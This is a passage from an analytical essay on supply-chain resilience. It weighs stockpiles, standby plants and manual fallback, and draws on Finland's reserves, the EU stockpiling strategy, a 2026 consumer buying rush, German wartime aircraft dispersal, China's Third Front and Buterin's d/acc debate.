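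Disruptions that long must be much rarer than ten-month ones. The table also leaves out the possibility of finding another supplier, which the region normally would within two years. So the plant is the better choice mainly when a failure is so widespread that there is nobody else to buy from, or when the good can't be stored for long.

A stockpile and a standby plant together may be better than either a stockpile or a running plant alone. Suppose the region builds the plant but leaves it idle, at a cost of $1.5 million a year, and needs four months to start it. The stockpile covers those months. Together they cost $2.5 million a year and prevent $76 million of the loss in a ten-month disruption (40 + 6 × 6), so they break even at an annual risk of 3.3%, half the break-even risk for the running plant. For a three-year disruption, they break even at 1.1%. But an idle plant's staff leave and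 its pumps seize up, so somebody has to start it every year to check that it still works.

Other options can be cheaper still. The next table compares six of them, with rough estimates of how quickly each would help.

| Option | Starts to help | Lasts | Main cost | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | At once | Until they run out | Storage and spoilage | A failure longer than planned |
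| Spare capacity at existing plants | In days or weeks | As long as inputs do | Idle machines | A fault in the plants' shared software |
| Several suppliers | In days with a contract, months without | Indefinitely | Slightly higher prices | A worldwide fault, or blocked transport |
| Repair skills | In hours or weeks | Until spare parts run out | Training and wages | Damage at many sites at once |
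| Manual fallback | In minutes or hours | As long as staff can keep up | Hand controls and drills | Ruined machines |
| Standby local plant | In weeks or months | As long as inputs do | Upkeep and test runs | Missing inputs, or the same controllers |

Manual fallback and repair skills are probably the best places to start in preparing for a software failure, because they cost little and don't depend on the software that failed. In 2015, Ukrainian grid workers restored power by hand within hours. A second supplier is good value against most ordinary shocks, as the research on trade found, but helps much less if the failure hits every supplier. The standby plant is the slowest option and among the most expensive, so it makes sense only for goods that people can't go months without.

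### What Finland keeps in store

Finland, which has a long border with Russia and depends heavily on shipping, has prepared for interrupted supplies for decades. In April 2026, during a war in the Middle East, the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finland has no shortage of fuels or grain* (2026) reported that the state held enough grain for nine months of normal consumption, three months more than the legal minimum. The country also had at least five months' fuel.

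Finland uses both grain stockpiles and home production. Its farms normally grow all the grain its people eat, and its food system as a whole is 80% self-sufficient. If the grain harvest fell by half, the nine-month stock would fill the gap for about 18 months, which leaves Finland much better off than it would be with only the stock or only the farms.

The system also includes standby capacity. The National Emergency Supply Agency (2025) lists among its measures a coal power station at Meri-Pori, a floating terminal for imported gas, stocks of peat for fuel and a network of shops that prepare to stay open in a crisis. Companies do much of the work, and the agency coordinates them.

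The agency acknowledges that Finland needs a more secure supply of fertilizer and pesticides, better backup for its waterworks and more reliable grocery shops. Full grain stores are little help to a family if the local shop can't open, and next year's harvest depends partly on imported fertilizer. Neither stocks nor home production protects people from high prices. Finland's crude oil comes from the North Sea, but Finns still paid more for fuel because oil is priced on the world market.

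The European Union is trying to coordinate similar efforts across 27 countries. The European Commission's *EU stockpiling strategy* (2025) describes stockpiling as expensive and tells governments to weigh it against other tools, such as contracts for delivery at short notice, recycling, substitutes and more production at home. It also suggests virtual stockpiles, in which a company typically agrees to keep goods available for the government instead of moving them to a public warehouse.

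Contracts and virtual stockpiles are cheap because many customers can rely on the same goods, but the goods may run out if all the customers need them on the same day. The Commission expects shortages that hit every member state at once to become more common, so it wants larger shared reserves. It is also considering a store of equipment for repairing undersea cables. That seems a good use of money, since a few sets could be used to repair many cables, while a second cable protects only one route.

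Some goods cannot be stockpiled for long. The Commission's example is medical radioisotopes, radioactive materials that doctors use in scans and treatment. Fluorine-18, which is common in cancer scans, loses half its radioactivity in less than two hours, so hospitals already get it from machines on site or a short drive away. Because local production is the normal way to make fluorine-18, nobody has to justify it as insurance.

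### The buying rush of November 2026

In autumn 2026, many Americans bought their own emergency supplies at about the same time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Britain and the Pentagon told people to get ready in October*, reports that by the evening of November 15, Costco had sold out of 21 of the 26 high-priced generators on its website. Lotz (2026), in *Doomsday prepping goes mainstream*, reports that sales at Survival Frog, a retailer of emergency food and radios, were 450% higher between October 27 and November 16 than in earlier weeks. Most of its recent buyers were new customers.

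None of this came from a physical shortage. Shops don't keep enough generators for everyone who might suddenly want one. If 1% of households normally buy a generator each year and another 1% decide to buy one this week, the extra buyers want a year's supply in seven days. Factories make more when orders rise in quiet times, but in a rush, a household that gets the last generator mostly takes it from another household.

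The rush began more than two weeks before the outages, so not all of these buyers were late. In late October the British government had advised families to store three days of water, food and cash, and the Pentagon reportedly wanted its major bases to be able to run on their own for 90 days. Early buyers may have been responding sensibly to official advice. People who waited until email and flights had failed had fewer generators to choose from.

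The evidence is also narrow, because the rush was large for only a few products and small for Costco as a whole. Its comparable US sales, excluding petrol, grew 8.1% in the four weeks to November 1, the same pace as before, although analysts at Mizuho, a bank, estimated that growth had reached 11–12% by early November. The rush supports the case for storing supplies early, but a generator shortage during a real blackout would be much worse because factories and trucks might have stopped too.

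### German aircraft factories in 1944

Germany's aircraft industry also prepared late. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), the Air Ministry completed a plan to disperse the industry in 1942, but military leaders disliked it because it was defensive, and industrialists objected to the cost. The general order to disperse came only in February 1944, when American bombers were attacking factories deep inside Germany. The new plan would split 27 main plants into 729 small ones. By the end of the war, production had moved to about 300.

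The German air force received 39,807 aircraft in 1944, when Allied intelligence had expected 22,440. Engineering and Science Monthly reports that production of single-engine fighters rose by 30% in March, just after the heavy raids of February, and had tripled by September.

Spare capacity is a better explanation for the March figure than dispersal, because factories could hardly have moved and increased their output within weeks. Before 1944 most aircraft plants ran one shift a day and could have made at least twice as much, and managers had been planning the increase for months. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945) gives a similar explanation for German industry as a whole, which had plenty of idle machinery and large stocks of goods. So an example that people might cite in favor of dispersal is partly evidence for stocks and spare capacity.

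Dispersal was expensive and disrupted production. One German official estimated that it required 20% more workers. Junkers, a large manufacturer, said it spent about 50 million marks on dispersal and lost three months of engine production by moving into tunnels at Nordhausen. The survey estimates that bombing reduced German output by about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when Germany built 53,000. About half of that loss came from damage to factories and the other half from dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. According to the survey, Germany would probably have lost as many aircraft or more without dispersal, so for a while dispersal prevented at least as many losses as it caused.

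By the end of 1944, bombing had disrupted the railways between factories that made parts of the same aircraft, some of them several hundred miles apart. Even undamaged factories could not get engines or wings. Dispersal had made each stage of production harder to destroy, but it also made every aircraft depend on more journeys. A region with a complete bakery in each town would not have this weakness, provided each bakery had flour.

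The Germans also tried two ways of hiding factories. The survey compares a forest factory at Gauting with an underground one at Kematen:

| | Forest factory | Underground factory |
|---|---|---|
| Construction time | 2 months | 10 months, and still unfinished |
| Cost | 700,000 marks | 4,076,000 marks |
| Usable production space | 60,000 square feet | 27,000 square feet |
| Working time lost to air raids | 50 hours a month | None |

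Production space cost about 13 times as much per square foot underground as in a forest factory. The forest factory was the better buy, since the Allies never found the exact location of one. But hiding a factory from bombers would not protect it from a flaw in its software.

These costs in marks don't include the worst harm, which was to the concentration camp prisoners who dug the tunnels at Nordhausen and worked in them. About 20,000 prisoners died in the camp system that supplied this labor.

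### China's Third Front

From 1964, China dispersed industry on a far larger scale to prepare for a possible war with the United States or the Soviet Union. Naughton's *The Third Front* describes a plan for a huge, self-sufficient industrial base in the remote southwest and west that would keep producing if enemies attacked the coast. The programme took about 40% of the national construction budget between 1964 and 1980.

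The Third Front produced railways, mines, arms factories and new cities. Panzhihua, a steel city in the mountains of Sichuan, exists because of it and now makes rails for China's high-speed network. But remote sites were expensive to build on and to supply. If factories there produced a third less than the same money would have produced near the coast, China gave up about 13% of what its total construction budget could have produced (0.40 × 1/3). The war China was preparing for never came, so nobody knows how well the factories would have protected the country.

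The investment did bring lasting benefits to the places that received it. *Industrialization from Scratch* (Fan and Zou, 2017) compares areas that planners chose for military reasons with less favoured ones. Two decades after the programme ended, areas that had received more investment had larger and more productive private sectors, largely because of new firms. This is good evidence that a factory can leave useful skills and industry behind, but it does not show that the Third Front was worth its cost nationally, because the same money might have created more firms elsewhere.

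The Third Front's projects were geographically dispersed, but central planners controlled them and did not let local leaders start their own. Naughton, in *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years*, calls the Third Front a display of "enormous and arbitrary state power". A country can therefore have factories in hundreds of valleys and still depend on a few people in the capital to decide what they make.

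### Buterin's argument for decentralized defence

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin argues for spreading out power as well as production. He distinguishes technologies that make it easier to attack from those that make it easier to defend. People tend to accept a strong ruler who promises to protect them when defence is hard, but they can stay safe and govern themselves when it is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. Many plans for surviving advanced AI would give a small group great power, which creates a new danger if that group is incompetent or malicious. Buterin would rather speed up defensive technologies that work without anyone in charge, an approach he calls d/acc, for "decentralized" or "defensive" acceleration.

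Local production is a form of physical defence. Buterin considers resilient infrastructure the most underrated kind, partly because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. Tools that let people live comfortably while relying less on long international supply chains would save lives and be of little use to an attacker.

Buterin praises Starlink, a satellite internet service, for keeping Ukraine connected during the war, but it is a poor example of local capacity. It needs little equipment on the ground, but one American company runs it, and a software failure in July 2025 took it down worldwide for about two and a half hours. Starlink is an excellent backup for a damaged phone network, but it carries a common-cause risk because a single failure can disconnect all its users at once.

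In a later essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) points out that many technologies that help people survive also help them prosper. Solar panels and batteries, for instance, provide cheap energy every day and backup power in a blackout. This everyday value is the best answer to the problem of cost. If selling a profitable by-product cut the chemical plant's extra cost to $1 million a year, the plant would break even at a risk of 1.7% and beat the stockpile in a ten-month disruption. But such plants are hard to find. Adidas's small shoe factories, for example, were meant to cover their own costs but did not.

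Critics in AI safety have objected that there may not be enough time to build better defences gradually. If AI matches people within three years and far surpasses them three years after that, they argue, society must also slow down the dangerous technology. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism. In response, he suggested legal liability, including for owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to do catastrophic harm. In case that wasn't enough, he also suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

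Both measures would affect local producers. A small workshop might struggle to insure against the harm a hacked machine could do. A cut in computing power would itself be a large, deliberate loss of AI services, so producers who could still work without AI would become very valuable.

### Coordination, and who pays

The physicist Michael Nielsen admires much of Buterin's vision but doubts that people will build enough of it. Safety is a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they paid for it, so markets supply too little. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) objects that Buterin does not explain how to change the market to fix this. He also thinks it is very hard to separate defensive technologies from offensive ones. For example, the kind of 3D printer that made face shields in 2020 now makes drone parts in Ukraine.

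Another criticism comes from *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which argues that the plan relies on engineers choosing to build only the right things and on other people continuing to reward them with approval for generations. That approval may not last if other work pays better, because incentives often shape a culture.

Buterin agrees that money is a problem and has worked on new ways to fund public goods. One is quadratic funding, which adds to private donations in a way that favours projects with many small donors. He acknowledges the criticism that it becomes a popularity contest in which useful but invisible work gets nothing. A newer method asks people to compare pairs of projects and uses AI models to extend their judgements to thousands of others. These methods suit a free pump design, which somebody has to pay for only once, but seem less suitable for a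 plant that needs $4 million every year for decades, since donors may lose interest after a few uneventful years.

The chemical plant shows why the market won't pay either. If the risk of a cut-off is 10% a year, the plant prevents an average loss of $6 million a year and costs $4 million. Split evenly among 400,000 residents, that is a gain of $15 each for a payment of $10. Everyone would come out ahead, but each resident does even better by letting the others pay, because the water will be clean for all of them or for none. Meanwhile, the owner loses $4 million a year by staying open.

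A compulsory charge solves this problem. Finland pays for its emergency supplies from a fund outside the ordinary state budget, which may protect them from cuts in years without a crisis. The European Commission suggests tax incentives and guarantees for companies that hold stocks. Either approach needs a government that can collect money and decide which plants should receive it, so even very decentralized production may need a central body to pay for it.
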